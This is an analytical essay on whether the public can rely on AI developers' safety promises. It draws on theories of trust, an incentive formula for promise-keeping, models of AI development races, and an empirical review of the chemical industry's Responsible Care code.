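Levi thinks trust usually depends on a third party who has vetted the trusted person or will punish them for a breach. Few house buyers inspect the wiring themselves, for example. They rely on a surveyor who wants to keep getting work. Large customers, auditors, journalists and regulators could do the same for the public with AI developers. If they had enough access and influence, a non-user would not need her own relationship with the company to trust it.

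Large customers, auditors and journalists each have interests of their own. A large customer can demand tests that members of the public could not, but it will mainly demand tests that protect itself. An auditor has a professional reputation to protect but, if the developer pays the fee, also has a reason to please the developer. Journalists gain readers by exposing broken promises, so their interests are fairly close to the public's, but they depend on someone inside the company to tell them when a promise has been broken.

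Regulators have the most power, because they can demand documents and impose penalties, and they answer to governments that non-users can vote out. But they may still know too little. *Regulatory Trust* (2009) describes how officials who approve new drugs or oversee new financial products must make high-stakes choices about risks they poorly understand, and argues that this uncertainty erodes the public's trust in regulators. Officials deciding whether a new AI model is safe would face a similar problem.

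Relying on intermediaries therefore raises Hardin's question about them too. Levi accepts this, writing that how much risk a truster takes depends partly on the trustworthiness of the people who supply her with information and punish breaches. Each checker may need another checker, but these later judgements can be easier than the first. An audit firm or a regulator's AI office is much smaller than the industry it examines, and Hardin allowed that people can sometimes trust a small agency. Several checkers with conflicting interests are also harder to mislead or buy off together, since a journalist, for example, has an incentive to report what an auditor missed.

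### Cooperation without trust

Citizens who can't trust a government in Hardin's sense may still find it reassuringly predictable, because they have seen how it behaved in the past and know roughly how its offices work. Hardin called such confidence *quasi-trust*. Someone who posts a tax return and expects the tax office to process it has quasi-trust in the office, though she knows nobody there. She can also have quasi-trust in a company that has published its test results on time for years. Her confidence is only as good as the rules and habits behind it, and it gives her little basis for predicting what the company will do in a situation it has never faced.

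Cook, Hardin and Levi argue that institutions secure much of the cooperation that people credit to trust. In a small community, someone may keep an agreement because the neighbours would hear if she broke it. Business partners can trade without trusting each other because the state enforces their contracts. An employer can give great responsibility to a worker whose work she can monitor. Professional societies regulate their own members.

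These devices apply unevenly to AI developers. There are few leading developers, so news of a broken promise would spread quickly if somebody discovered it. Contracts protect customers, but non-users can't enforce a company's voluntary promise to the public. Monitoring would work for someone with access to the company's tests and records. Professional discipline is largely missing, since no professional body can bar an AI engineer from practice as a medical board can bar a doctor.

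Rules that make members of a group reliable towards each other may not protect anyone else. *Whom Can We Trust?* cites the Maghribi traders, medieval merchants who developed rules for their long-distance trade with one another because the trade was profitable. The rules protected the traders, and one who cheated could lose friends and status as well as income. AI developers could likewise become very reliable partners to each other, for instance by sharing warnings about hackers, without making people outside the industry any safer.

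### Incentives and distrust

Much of Hardin's theory therefore doesn't fit the relation between the public and an AI developer. Most people have no relationship with the company and can't know the people inside it. But they can still ask whether the company would lose more by breaking a particular promise than by keeping it. They can at least partly check the answer by reading the law, looking at what the company sells and to whom, and asking who would find out about a breach. The answer doesn't depend on the founder's character, and they can check it again after the founder leaves. If the company would lose more by a breach, a non-user can reasonably rely on the promise, although this isn't trust on Hardin's definition.

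The public can check a company's incentives without assuming the worst about it. James Madison, a framer of the American constitution, held what Hardin called a theory of liberal distrust. He wanted a government too weak to do great harm, so he favoured limits that would bind whoever was in office. Cook, Hardin and Levi think that distrust can often produce more cooperation than trust, because it leads people to build institutions such as checks and balances.

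Hardin may not have been entitled to recommend distrust, because in his account citizens who know too little about officials to trust them also know too little to distrust them. Levi argues instead that distrust may be appropriate precisely because people can't judge the motives of those they depend on. The two views are compatible if Madison's distrust is a way of designing institutions and not a belief about anyone in particular. A bank requires two signatures on large payments without believing that any of its staff are thieves. In the same way, the public can demand outside checks on a developer without evidence that its managers are dishonest.

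The case for such precautions is strongest when one side has much more power than the other. A developer could do enormous harm to a non-user, who could do almost nothing in return, so it has little to fear from ignoring her. Levi makes a similar point about workers and managers, and about citizens who want to protect themselves from the state, arguing that people have good reason to be wary where basic interests may diverge. This reason remains even when a company behaves well, because good behaviour doesn't change how much power it has.

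Distrust can also go too far. *Whom Can We Trust?* warns that deep and widespread distrust of a government, unlike healthy scepticism, can make cooperation break down. Even healthy scepticism is useful only if institutions are open enough for people to see what they are doing. In *Trustworthy Government*, Levi (2022) describes politicians who encourage distrust of government and then cut its budget, so that it serves people badly and gives them real grounds for distrust. Something similar could happen with AI developers. If the public assumed that every safety promise was worthless, a developer would gain no more goodwill by keeping an expensive promise than by breaking it.

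## When keeping a safety promise pays a company

Whether a company would lose more by breaking a promise than by keeping it depends on how the immediate gain from breaking it compares with losses that come later, or never. Economists first made this comparison for ordinary goods, to explain why anyone would make a good washing machine, for example, when buyers often can't tell it from a bad one until they have used it for a year.

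*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explains when a firm will keep its promises even if no court enforces them and its managers aren't honest. A firm that sells a shoddy machine at the price of a good one makes extra money once, but its customers then find out, tell everyone else and never come back. The firm therefore keeps its quality up only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain.

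### The formula

The same reasoning works for a safety promise, with allowances for legal penalties and for breaches that nobody discovers. It needs five quantities:

- G, the company's gain from breaking the promise now, such as the revenue from a launch it had promised to delay
- V, the yearly value to the company of being trusted, such as the profit from customers who would otherwise leave
- δ (delta), the weight the company gives to next year's money compared with this year's, between 0 and 1
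- p, the chance that someone notices the breach and traces it to the company
- S, the penalty the company then pays, such as a fine or damages

If someone does trace the breach, the company loses V next year, the year after that, and so on. It values these losses today at δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1 − δ). It also pays S. All this happens only with probability p, so keeping the promise pays when

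G ≤ p × (δV/(1 − δ) + S)

Suppose a company would gain $100 million by breaking a promise, and being trusted is worth $20 million a year to it. If its discount factor δ is 0.9, all future years of trust are worth $180 million today.

| δ | p | S | Expected loss from a breach | Does keeping the promise pay when G = 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 90 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 30 | 105 | Yes |
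| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 108 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 | No |
| 0.6 | 1 | 30 | 60 | No |

A modest penalty or a slightly better chance of detection is enough to make a patient company keep its promise. Neither is enough for the impatient company, which breaks its promise even when it is certain to be found out. The risk of failure can make a company this impatient even if its managers are not reckless. If next year's money is worth 0.9 of this year's and the company has a one-in-three chance of failing each year, its discount factor δ is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6.

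Klein and Leffler's model is the special case in which every buyer learns of the cheating (p = 1) and no court punishes it (S = 0). At an interest rate of 5%, a firm in this case would turn down a one-time gain from cheating of up to twenty times V. They also found that when competition pushes prices down to cost, V is zero and every firm cheats. Customers have to pay somewhat more than the product costs to make, or the firm loses nothing by cheating. Strong price competition between AI developers would therefore weaken their reasons to keep promises.

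### The five conditions

Five conditions make the inequality more likely to hold:

- Continuing relationship: the company expects to go on dealing with people whose trust it values, which raises V and δ.
- Detection: someone outside the company would notice a breach.
- Attribution: they could show which company was responsible.
- Cost to the company: the breach would cost the company itself a lot, through lost business or penalties.
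- No advantage to rivals: keeping the promise doesn't hand the market to competitors, which keeps G down.

The value of p depends on both detection and attribution, and one can be easy when the other is hard. Everybody would notice an epidemic, but investigators might have only an even chance of showing which company's model, if any, had helped cause it. If a developer fails to publish a promised safety report, it is clearly responsible, but the omission could go unnoticed unless someone is keeping track.

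A large penalty can make up for a weak relationship, and a valuable relationship can make up for the lack of a penalty. But neither helps if p is zero, because the right-hand side is then zero. For promises as vague as the Dumfries House Principles, p is close to zero.

### Harm the company doesn't pay for

The inequality comes out the same whether the breach in the example does $10 million or $10 billion of harm to the public, because the public's loss isn't a term in it. That loss affects the company's decision only through V, if customers leave because of it, or through S, if a court or regulator makes the company pay.

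Even a court that awards full damages can't collect more than the company owns. Lawyers call someone who can't pay for the harm they cause *judgment-proof*. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it risks only its $100 million.

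The utility may also run the plant less carefully. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth the cost to society. But a company with $600 million in assets can't lose more than that. The company won't buy the safeguard, because it reduces the company's own expected losses by only 1% of $600 million, or $6 million.

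This assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Buying the safeguard would then spare it the whole expected payment of $12 million (2% of $600 million), which is more than the safeguard costs. Shavell proves that a negligence rule leads some companies to take proper care when they would be careless under strict liability. However, the court has to know what proper care would have been, which is difficult when experts disagree about how to test a new technology.

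A company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, and this limit covers lost trust and penalties together. The company's market value already includes the profits it expects to make from being trusted, so a judgment that bankrupts it also wipes out those profits. Adding V and S in full can therefore overstate what the owners stand to lose.

Insurance could help, but judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would cover losses he would never have paid. Governments can make insurance compulsory. That works well if insurers can see how careful their clients are and charge accordingly, but if they can't, Shavell's fully insured company takes no care at all. Governments could also admit only companies with enough assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory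 liability insurance*, warns that this may shut out some that should be allowed to operate. Safety regulation and the threat of prison don't depend on what a company can pay.

### Breaches that end the game

The formula assumes that the company will still need people's trust next year, but a breach could change that. If one reckless launch gave a company such a lead that its customers had nowhere else to go, V would no longer deter it. The only deterrent left would be p × S, which is 15 in the example with a penalty of 30, while the gain would be much larger than 100. The company would be in the same position as Trifonov when he kept the officer's last loan, except that it would have ended the relationship itself.

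A breach could also cause a disaster that destroys the company. That risk gives the company a reason to be careful even if nobody could trace the disaster to it. If a breach had a 10% chance of destroying a company worth 500, it would add 50 to the company's expected loss. But if the same disaster cost the public 500,000, the public's expected loss would be 50,000, so the company would be taking into account only a thousandth of the danger.

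### Reputations that companies share

If buyers can't tell which company made a bad product, they may stop buying from the whole industry. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, describes this as a "reputation commons". Like a shared pasture, the industry's reputation suffers because each company bears only part of the damage it causes. Suppose four companies share the blame for any breach equally. The one at fault loses 5 a year in trust instead of 20. With δ at 0.9, p at 0.5 and S at 30, its expected loss from breaking its promise drops from 105 to 37.5, so it breaks the promise. The other three also lose 5 a year each for a breach they didn't commit.

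Companies in this position have a reason to write common rules, but each would prefer that the others do the work of following them. Lenox expects some to stay out and benefit from the industry's better reputation without following the rules. Others may join to protect themselves from criticism and then ignore the rules, as he and a colleague found in the chemical industry. The industry can't do much about either group, because antitrust law limits how companies can punish others jointly, and a member that dislikes a penalty can leave. A few companies may still find it worthwhile to support the rules, usually those with the most to lose from a scandal or a new law.

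All this depends on outsiders being unable to tell companies apart. That probably applies less to AI developers than to chemical makers, because there are few leading developers and the public knows their names. People will know whom to blame if one company's chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, but they may not if a criminal gang uses several companies' models to plan an attack.

### Promises made to head off a law

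Companies may also make a promise to avoid a law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies first decide how much to cut pollution voluntarily. The public then decides whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. Companies may therefore cut pollution just enough that a campaign isn't worthwhile.

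Suppose a law would give the public protection worth 60, and campaigning for it would cost 20, leaving a net gain of 40. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth 41, a campaign could add only 19 more at a cost of 20, so the public has no reason to campaign. The public ends up slightly better off than if it had campaigned, and the companies avoid the stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identify conditions under which both sides gain this way.

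But if campaigning cost 50, protection worth 11 would be enough to prevent the law. The people at risk from AI models are numerous, scattered and mostly not customers, so organising would be expensive for them, and companies can prevent a campaign by offering them a little protection.

The result also depends on companies making their improvements before the public decides whether to campaign for a law. A factory that has installed filters is unlikely to remove them after the campaign ends, but a promise to halt a dangerous model at some future date is easier to abandon. The threat of a law then protects the public only while it remains credible, and a new campaign would cost as much as the first. The threat also has the same problem as shared reputation, because a law provoked by one company's breach would bind all of them.

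### Rivals

A company's gain from breaking a promise, G, depends partly on its competitors. If they all delayed their models too, a developer that kept a promise to delay would lose some sales but few customers, so G would be smaller.

The first full application of this reasoning to AI developers came from three researchers then at OpenAI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, considered two companies that can each develop AI responsibly or cut corners. With some invented numbers, company A's profits might look like this:

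| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10 | 2 |
| A cuts corners | 12 | 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns 2 more by cutting corners. If B faces the same numbers, both companies cut corners and earn 4, although they could have earned 10 each by being careful. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem and list five factors that make cooperation more likely:

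- High trust: each company thinks the other will probably be careful.
- Shared upside: both do well if both are careful (the 10).
- Low exposure: a company loses little by being careful alone (the 2).
- Low advantage: a company gains little by cutting corners alone (the 12).
- Shared downside: both do badly if both cut corners (the 4).

Suppose customers punish a company that cuts corners when its rival doesn't, so that its payoff falls from 12 to 9. A now prefers to be careful if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If each company earned 3 instead of 4 when both cut corners, that threshold would drop to one half. "Trust" in this list is only an estimate of what a rival will do, so Hardin would probably call it reliance.

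The first table is pessimistic because of several assumptions. Askell and colleagues assume that arriving first is at least moderately valuable, though they note evidence that latecomers often do better. To study a bad case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this. Finally, they assume that companies interact only once. Real companies interact repeatedly and can retaliate, which makes cooperation easier, unless AI progresses so fast that the first round decides the outcome.

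Drug companies also want to be first, yet they don't generally compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. Industry bodies can also work if a regulator backs them. Askell and colleagues cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf. Its relative success may be partly due to its agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

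### Races

A race makes the formula harder to satisfy. It raises G, because a company that delays may lose its lead, and it lowers δ, because a company that falls behind may not stay in business long enough to benefit from its good reputation.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger increases with more teams and more hostility between them. It also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risk.

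Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. They find that firms have more trouble pacing themselves rather than racing if they can hide their progress for a while, because one can build up a lead before its rival responds. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When that risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

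The two results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish a rival that speeds up, while teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model choose their level of safety only once. Knowing about a rival tempts players to cut safety in both models, but in Fudenberg and Koh's the threat of punishment also deters them. AI developers are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms because they release new models every few months and watch each other closely. Publishing what their unreleased models can do would then make restraint easier.

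The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down purely out of self-interest, which is encouraging, but they consider only their own lost profits. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and 5% if they kept pace with safety research. If racing added a roughly constant yearly chance of disaster, the firms would be better off both keeping pace only if that chance exceeded about 5%. Most people outside the firms would want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

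*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how racing might affect the risk of catastrophe as three companies advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Forcing each company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, reduces the chance only to 53.6%.

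The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the rivalry so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that developers will race. It shows that if they do, little of the racing comes from impatience or indifference to the harm they do one another, and the rest has to come from the wish to beat rivals. The model's finding about promises is more general. When one company slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit requires a rule that binds everyone. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, and in the model it doesn't slow the race.

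People may not weigh risk as carefully as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development. The researchers had also predicted a difference between the higher-risk and lower-risk versions of the game, but the data didn't support it. If company boards behave similarly, greater danger may not slow a race as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A laboratory game is weak evidence about boards, but it suggests watching the companies in second and third place.

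### Cheap promises and costly signals

A company that plans to break a promise can make it as easily as one that plans to keep it, so the public learns very little from the words alone. A promise is more informative if it would be expensive for an insincere company to make.

Suppose the company in the first example deposits 30 with an independent body and forfeits it if anyone proves a breach. This raises S from 0 to 30. A sincere company loses only the use of the money for a while. An insincere company would have gained 10 by breaking its promise, but now expects to lose 5. The deposit is evidence of good intentions, and it also gives an insincere company a reason to keep its promise.

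Klein and Leffler thought that ordinary business spending could work in the same way. A firm that has spent heavily on advertising its name loses that investment if it ruins its reputation. This works only if the firm can't recover the money. A data centre is expensive, but its owner could sell it after a scandal, so building one gives little reason to trust a developer's promises.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that binding commitments help people cooperate when they can't trust each other, but also make threats more credible and can leave no way out when something goes wrong. For example, a developer that could not reverse a promise to release its model's weights would have to release them even if the model turned out to be dangerous.

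### Users who trust and users who check

In the formula, p is fixed. In practice it depends on how much effort people put into checking, and they may check less once they trust the company. *Trust or Check* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this, defining trust as checking less often, much as Levi does. Developers choose between safe AI, which costs more to make, and unsafe AI, which may bring a penalty. Users can choose to always use the AI, never use it, or check it and stop using it if it proves unsafe. Some users start to trust a developer after three safe rounds and then check only a quarter of the time.

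In the main simulations, a developer earns 4 in each round that a user adopts its product, safety costs 0.5 a round, and the penalty for unsafe AI is only 0.1 a round. Over ten rounds with a user who never checks, a safe developer earns 35 and an unsafe one earns 39. If the user always checks, the unsafe developer loses that user after the first round and earns just 3.9. When penalties are low, the incentive to be safe therefore comes mostly from checking. If the penalty were 1, a safe developer would earn more than an unsafe one even with users who never checked.

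When checking took users little effort, developers in the simulations settled on safe AI. When it took moderate effort, users stopped checking because the products were safe, developers took advantage, users started checking again, and the cycle repeated. When it took a lot of effort, developers made unsafe products and users eventually stopped using them. Developers stayed safe at higher levels of checking effort when the simulated users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying whoever was doing well, because a few users always kept checking.

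Bashir and colleagues conclude that AI will be both safe and widely used only if penalties exceed the cost of safety and users can afford checks. They acknowledge that their model leaves out differences between users and the difficulty of seeing what went wrong. It also leaves out people who don't use AI, so all the harm from unsafe AI falls on those who chose to use it.

That omission makes another of the model's outcomes, in which unsafe AI remains in wide use, especially relevant. This outcome is stable when users still benefit from an unsafe product and the penalty is lower than the cost of safety. An AI system that serves its users well but endangers other people meets the first condition, so the developer's incentive to make it safe has to come almost entirely from the penalty.

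## The chemical industry's Responsible Care code

Chemical plants can poison people downwind who have never bought anything from the companies that own them. In 1989 the American chemical industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a voluntary code under which companies promised to keep improving their safety and to cut pollution by more than the law required.

American plants also have to report serious accidents and toxic emissions to the government, whether or not their owners have signed the code. Economists could therefore compare the records of members and non-members, which is rarely possible with a voluntary promise.

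### An industry with one reputation

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, followed. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. The industry's own polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Union Carbide's accident therefore hurt companies with good records too, and they could do little about it individually.

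Other dangerous industries have not needed a code. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, counted only about seven environmental codes among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States. Drug makers had no plans for one, although a 1998 study estimated that drug side effects killed more than 100,000 Americans a year. Nash argues that this is because people notice when a medicine makes them better. Chemical companies sell mainly to other manufacturers, so the public hears about them when there is an explosion. The chemical industry also has a few very large companies, such as Du Pont, with enough at stake to support a code even if smaller firms do nothing.

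The membership figures fit this account. King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to belong if they were large, concentrated on chemicals or had names that business students recognised. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to belong, perhaps because they had the most to gain from looking responsible.

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major crisis in the industry, and that this harm decreased after the companies formed a body to regulate themselves. Their shared reputation was therefore a motive for the code, and the companies seem to have got the protection they wanted. This doesn't prove that the plants became safer, since the code might only have reassured people.

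### What members promised

The trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, made the code a condition of membership. The code had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices on subjects such as emergency planning, pollution and how customers handle chemicals.

The practices covered what a company had to organise but didn't specify the results it had to achieve. For example, members had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each chose its own targets. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices. It would have been hard to prove that any member had broken this promise.

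Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. At first, only a consultant who totaled the figures saw individual companies' results. From 1996, a committee of the association's board learned which companies were lagging, and board members and staff urged those companies to do more. Nash reports that some companies apparently resigned under this pressure. A company could also invite a review of its management systems, but the reviewers were mostly managers from the industry, and the company decided who could read the report. About half the members had had a review by July 2000.

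The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled one. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association needed its members' fees, and antitrust law restricted how far it could punish them.

Outsiders who tried to check compliance with the code learned little. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded and that only 17% of those answered all nine questions. When the group tried again in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to give the information.

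In 1989 it was unclear whether such a code could work. Some economists expected careless companies to join for the good name and change nothing. Other scholars thought that embarrassment in front of fellow chief executives, new professional values and shared technical advice could improve conduct without penalties. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized companies that gave some support to both views. Managers at some companies said they had only written down what they already did, while other companies had put senior managers in charge and spent heavily.

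Membership could even lower a company's expected penalty for carelessness without making its plant any safer. After an accident, the company could cite the code as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and so had not been negligent, and a court might agree.

### Whether members cleaned up faster

King and Lenox tested the code using the Toxic Release Inventory, a government register of factory emissions. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and because the members were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

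King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is much more harmful than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. They measured a company's improvement as the yearly change in the average score of its plants.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 than before, but that was because non-members sped up, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace.

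This comparison could mislead if members differed from other companies in some lasting way, for instance by making products that are harder to clean up. King and Lenox also used a fixed-effects model, which compares each company with itself over time. The estimated effect of membership was still negative, but it was no longer statistically significant. Most members belonged throughout 1990–1996, so the model could estimate the effect only from the few companies that joined late or left early. King and Lenox concluded that they couldn't firmly say the code had slowed members down, but were more confident that it hadn't speeded them up.

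They raised another doubt about their result. If members reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, the members would have looked dirtier than they were.

The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also criticized the study for relying partly on plants' own reports of how their output had changed, which were unreliable. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the ratio of new output to old as 0.8, 8 or 80. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they used employee numbers instead and dealt directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join.

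They needed a factor that made a company more likely to join the code but did not otherwise affect the plant they were studying, so they used the characteristics of the company's other plants. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might push Dow to join, but it wouldn't by itself clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. In a second approach, they used whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

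The 2013 published version of the study covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase from joining equaled roughly four years of the average decline.

The raw figures look more favorable to the code. In an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reported that pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and 2.6% a year at other plants. A trade association could honestly quote these numbers, but they don't show what the code contributed, because members started from a much higher level and had larger plants in dirtier parts of the industry.

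It is harder to explain why joining would make a plant dirtier. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that regulators may have inspected members less, or that companies treated the good publicity as a substitute for cleaning up, but their data couldn't settle the question. The safer conclusion, which King and Lenox also reached, is that the code did not reduce members' pollution.

### Why accidents fell

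The same two economists found that the code did much better on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents that killed at least one person or sent three or more to hospital. Their published study, also from 2013, covers 2,963 plants over the same years as the pollution study. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

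That estimate is probably too high. Members' plants had more accidents than others, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, and the code looks successful only after an adjustment for how dangerous those plants were. The adjustment is very large. In the version in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, it implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants without the code, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. The estimate also passed only a lenient statistical test, and the effect on fatal accidents alone was not statistically significant.

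A second method, which matched members' plants with outside plants that had been about as likely to join, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This estimate is more believable, and the reduction is still significant. Across about 1,000 member plants, it means roughly seven fewer serious accidents a year. At $26 million of property damage each, that saved the companies about $180 million a year.

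Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by who paid for each kind of harm. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, injures its workers and raises its insurance and liability costs. Much of the prevention was also cheap, because managers could avoid accidents by being more attentive, and workers had good reason to help. But cutting pollution usually meant buying equipment or redesigning a process. Some of the pollutants were unregulated, so a company that stopped emitting them might save nothing.

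Suppose a company can spend $1 million on better valves that remove a one-in-ten chance of an explosion that would cost it $26 million. It saves $2.6 million on average and should buy the valves whether or not it has promised anything. If it could spend the $1 million on a filter that prevents $2.6 million worth of illness among its neighbours, the public would gain just as much. But the company would lose $1 million, unless a court or regulator made it pay for the illness.

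These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what a code without penalties can do. It can remind managers of precautions that are already profitable, and it may tell them how to take them. Chief executives who had to sign a yearly report and face their peers apparently gave safety more attention. But the code couldn't make an unprofitable precaution profitable, so a promise that mainly protected outsiders remained weak.

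The benefit for safety may also have been temporary. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the code may have helped mainly in its first years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up. Another possibility is that the original method was flawed. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had used the share of a company's emissions that fell under strict air-pollution rules to predict whether it would join, but in the later data this share no longer predicted membership.

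### What outside certification changed

From 2005, members had to hire accredited outside auditors to certify their headquarters and a sample of their plants, and to renew the certificate every three years. Many critics had asked for this. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no detectable effect on accidents.

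The most likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems rather than results. An auditor checked that a company had a process for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, so a plant with high emissions could still pass. The same problem could arise with the auditors that six AI developers agreed to hire in 2026, since a company can have an excellent procedure for testing its models and still release a dangerous one.

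Government rules also came to cover much of the code, from 13% of its original activities in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. Auditors who checked members' compliance with the code were therefore often confirming that they obeyed the law, which non-members had to do as well. Li and colleagues think companies were already taking the accident-prevention measures that suited them.

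Both studies could have missed a small effect. The 2014 working paper by Li and colleagues covered only 150 accidents over 16 years, and members' plants had none in 2004 or 2009. The 2013 draft on emissions contains hints that certified plants began to do better in 2009 and 2010, but the result did not hold up in every version of the analysis. Researchers also had to guess some companies' membership between 2002 and 2004 because the association refused to supply the records, despite repeated calls and emails.

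Government enforcement looks more effective in the same data. Li and colleagues found that plants had fewer accidents after federal safety inspectors visited or fined them. Enforcement may not have caused all of this drop, since inspectors often come because a plant has just had an accident, and most plants would not have another soon afterwards anyway.

### The industry's defence

The industry can point out that it became much cleaner while the code was in force. In King and Lenox's own data, its toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period they studied. They also note that members may have improved in ways that emissions don't measure. Nash describes interviews with 16 companies. Most had involved their employees more in local community relations, and all had begun to audit the firms that transported their chemicals.

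The code may have helped non-members too. If members' good example raised what people expected of everyone, or if members shared better techniques with their suppliers, comparing the two groups would understate the code's benefits. King and Lenox suggest that the code may also have drawn critics' attention towards companies outside it. These effects could plausibly explain why non-members improved faster after 1990, but emissions were also falling for other reasons. Plants had been reporting their toxic releases to the government since 1987, which gave neighbours and journalists figures they could use to criticise the plants.

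The council's more recent figures are mixed. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) shows members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants 6% lower than in 2017. The previous year's edition had shown a 2% increase since 2017, although 14% more plants were reporting. Auditors now visit nearly 1,200 members' plants. The head of the council told the trade publisher 3E that 2023 had been members' safest year, with no deaths among employees or contractors (*The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*).

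These figures are good news for people who work in the plants. They don't show what the code achieved, because they include no comparison with similar companies outside it. They also come from the council, which exists partly to defend the industry's reputation.

### Codes with a penalty behind them

Chemical distributors wrote a stricter code than chemical manufacturers did. Their trade association removed three companies in 1995 for refusing to take part in its checks, and nine more after it introduced compulsory on-site audits in 1998. The distributors' association was no more public-spirited than the manufacturers' association, and it wouldn't name the companies it had removed, but its members depended on the manufacturers for supplies.

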